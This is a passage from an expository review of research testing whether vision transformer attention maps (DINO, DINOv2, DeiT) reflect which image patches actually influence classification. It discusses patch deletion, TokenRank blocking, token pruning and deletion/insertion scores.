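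One way to avoid the problem is to disturb a whole region at once. Kang and colleagues did this for 4,375 photographs from 20 classes, in which people had marked the regions belonging to the object. They added random noise to the object's region, then to everything else, and compared the two drops in confidence. For DINO, this test and the average ratio agreed in 79.5% of the photographs on whether the object or the background mattered more. Agreement was 65.8% for MAE and 59.5% for the network trained with labels.

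The DINO figure is less impressive than it looks, because two independent tests that each gave the result "object" for 88% of photographs would agree on 79% of them by chance. The two tests also disturb the image differently, since noise corrupts the content of tokens without removing any. Still, for at least a fifth of the photographs, the result for DINO depended on the method.

### Whether attention predicts influence

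The one-at-a-time test needs 196 extra runs of the network per photograph, while an attention map comes from a single run. Kang and colleagues therefore checked whether attention could replace the deletions. They computed the same two ratios from the class token's attention map in the last layer, using attention weights in place of influence. The table shows how strongly the attention-based ratios correlated with the deletion-based ones across photographs.

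| Photographs | Ratio | DINO | MAE | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks right | Average | 0.806 | 0.329 | 0.228 |
| All three networks right | Maximum | 0.613 | 0.288 | 0.308 |
| At least one network wrong | Average | 0.825 | 0.584 | 0.168 |
| At least one network wrong | Maximum | 0.591 | 0.395 | 0.235 |

The correlation is strong for DINO. When its attention map puts more weight than usual outside the box, deleting patches there usually matters more too. GradCAM's heatmaps did far worse on the same test, with a correlation of 0.02 for DINO's average ratio on the photographs that all three networks got right.

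But each photograph contributes only one ratio from each map, so the correlation does not compare the maps patch by patch. Two maps can have the same ratio and disagree about nearly everything else, as in this invented case with the hull and sail inside the box:

| Patch | Influence when deleted | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Sail | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Water | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Sky | 0.01 | 0.20 |

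Both average ratios are 0.33, but the attention map is brightest on the sail, which has little influence, and is brighter on the sky than on the hull. Across the four patches, attention and influence have a correlation of −0.32.

The two ratios also use the same box, and this alone can make them rise and fall together. Kang and colleagues found photographs of rapeseed in which the box covers only a few plants, although the whole field is in flower. Any map that marks rapeseed will have a high ratio in these photographs. Box size may have a similar effect, since DINO's average ratio is higher for larger boxes.

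A shared box cannot be the whole explanation, because the other networks and GradCAM used the same boxes and had much weaker correlations. But it could explain much of the correlation between any two maps that both follow objects well, as DINO's attention maps do. One could separate the two explanations by comparing DINO's attention ratios with the influence ratios of the network trained with labels. If the correlation stayed near 0.8, DINO's attention would predict which photographs have influential backgrounds for any network, and would contain little information specific to DINO. An even more direct test would be to correlate the two maps across the 196 patches of each photograph, which Kang and colleagues already had the data to do.

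The maximum ratio is somewhat closer to a patch-level test because it depends on individual patches, and its correlation for DINO is lower, at about 0.6. Kang and colleagues also kept the influence values but replaced the box with the patches that received the most attention, trying sets of 5 to 80 patches and reporting the best match. For the photographs that all networks got right, DINO's average ratio still correlated at 0.791 with the one based on true boxes, but its maximum ratio correlated at only 0.200. Attention indicated fairly well which broad region mattered, but it was a poor guide to the location of the single most influential patch.

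### Removing many patches at once

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, removed whole groups of patches in order of attention. Their paper introduces a ranking called TokenRank, which counts indirect attention as well as direct. It treats a head's table of attention weights *A* as the probabilities of moving from one token to another, and finds the share of time *v* that a very long walk would spend on each token:

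$$v^{\top} A = v^{\top}$$

A token scores highly if it receives attention from tokens that also receive a lot of attention. Google's PageRank ranked web pages in the same way, using links instead of attention.

To compare rankings, Erel and colleagues blocked the top-ranked patch tokens in each head, so that no token could attend to them there, and gradually increased the number blocked. They measured classification accuracy on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using the public linear classifiers for DINO and DINOv2. The DINOv2 models had registers. The score is the average accuracy across all blocking levels, as a share of the original accuracy. A score of 1 would mean that blocking never reduced accuracy, and a lower score means that the top-ranked tokens included ones that classification depended on.

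| Ranking | DINO | DINOv2 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Based on the class token | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Based on the centre patch | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Total attention received | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| TokenRank | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.26 |

In both DINO and DINOv2, blocking the tokens that the class token attends to most did far more damage than blocking random ones, so attention does identify tokens that matter. But for DINO, the class token's ranking was the least effective of the four attention-based rankings.

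Blocking patches in the order ranked by the centre patch worked surprisingly well, and for DINO it did more damage than using the class token's ranking. Erel and colleagues show in example pictures that the centre patch attends mainly to its neighbours in DINO's early layers, so its ranking probably puts the middle of the photograph first, where the object usually is. Here too, a fixed central region would therefore be a harder baseline than random patches.

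Erel and colleagues ranked and blocked tokens only in the first half of the layers, so the experiment does not test the usual last-layer map. They did this because blocking in more layers made accuracy collapse too quickly to compare the rankings. The blocked tokens also stayed in the sequence. Skip connections carried their content forward, and the class token could attend to them again in the second half. The scores therefore measure how much the network depends on these tokens communicating in the first half, not whether it depends on the patches at all.

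In *Not All Patches Are What You Need*, Liang, Ge and colleagues (2022) tried the reverse, keeping the tokens with high attention and discarding the others to make vision transformers faster. At layers 4, 7 and 10 of DeiT-S, a small network trained with labels, they removed the patch tokens that received the least attention from the class token, averaged over heads. Keeping half of the tokens each time leaves an eighth at the end.

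| Tokens kept at each cut | Tokens left after the third cut | Accuracy without retraining | Accuracy when trained with the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 79.8% | |
| 90% | 73% | 79.7% | 79.9% |
| 70% | 34% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| 50% | 13% | 73.8% | 78.4% |

The network lost only 1.3 points when two thirds of its patch tokens had been removed by the end, though it had never trained with missing tokens. After training with tokens removed, it lost 0.4 points.

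All the tokens pass through the first three layers and part of the fourth before any are discarded, and by then the discarded ones have passed information to the others. Liang and colleagues give this as the reason discarding works. The result therefore does not show that the network can do without two thirds of the image. The comparison also does not include discarding tokens at random, so it does not show how much of the success is due to using attention to choose them.

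Liang and colleagues justify the ranking by treating attention's overlap with the object as evidence of importance. They call it natural to assume that a token's attention weight indicates its importance, since the weight scales what the token contributes. They also cite Caron and colleagues' finding that the class token attends more to the object than to its surroundings. But that finding concerns where attention falls in DINO, and they apply it to what a network trained with labels needs. Their own results are better evidence, and show that unimportant tokens are easy to find by the middle layers of that network.

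Liang and colleagues also built on *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), in which Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues showed that vision transformers cope well with missing patches. Naseer and colleagues removed patches at random, and also used DINO's attention to locate the object and remove patches from the foreground or the background. The networks they tested with DINO's attention were mainly trained with labels. These tests can show whether those networks need the regions that DINO highlights, but not whether DINO itself needs them.

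### Deletion scores and DINOv2

Researchers who develop explanation methods usually judge them with two scores. For the deletion score, they remove pixels in the order the map ranks them, most important first, and average the classifier's output for the correct class as they do so. A lower score is better because removing important pixels should make the output drop quickly. For the insertion score, they start with a blurred image and restore the pixels in the same order, so a higher score is better. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives a single number.

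Izadi and colleagues computed these scores for ten methods on DINOv2 models of four sizes. They did not include the last-layer class-token map, and the closest method they tested is attention rollout. The table gives the insertion score minus the deletion score, multiplied by 100.

| DINOv2 model | Attention rollout | GradCAM | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 24.0 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
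| Base | 19.1 | 32.5 | 41.4 |
| Large | 10.9 | 26.7 | 37.0 |
| Giant | 7.2 | 21.7 | 37.6 |

Rollout identifies the important pixels less well as the models grow. Similarly, in Lappe and Giese's results, the patches' share in the last layer declined with model size, but the causes may differ. Rollout multiplies more tables in a deeper network, which by itself makes the result more even, and GradCAM's scores also fall with size. The numbers don't directly measure how well the last-layer map would do.

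Izadi and colleagues propose activation patching, which inserts vectors inside the network. They run the network on a photograph and on a blank image. Throughout roughly the first two thirds of the layers, they copy the vectors for one patch and its immediate neighbours from the photograph run into the blank-image run, then record the score for the correct class. A high score means these few tokens are enough to suggest the class.

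This avoids the redundancy problem, because the hull and the sail would each raise the score on their own. But the copied tokens already contain content from the rest of the photograph, so a water token could score highly even if the water's pixels are irrelevant.

The two scores limit what any such table can establish. They use only the order of the pixels, so two maps with the same ranking get the same score, even if one gives the object 90% of the weight and the other 30%. A good score therefore cannot confirm that a patch twice as bright matters twice as much. Each removal also starts from an image that has already lost its more important pixels, so the later part of the curve describes the network's behaviour on badly damaged images. Izadi and colleagues also replaced deleted pixels with a constant value, which can reintroduce missingness bias.

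In one of their comparisons, the result depended heavily on the choice of score. They ranked patches by the effect of deleting each one, together with its neighbours, from the photograph, a test similar to the one Kang and colleagues used. On the large DINOv2 model, this ranking had a deletion score of 59.8, far worse than activation patching (43.1) and only slightly better than rollout (63.1). Its insertion score was 80.2, as good as activation patching (80.1). Redundancy is a likely reason for the difference. If a ranking places some interchangeable patches too low, they are deleted late, and the network can keep recognising the object from them. During insertion, the network needs only one of the interchangeable patches to appear early.
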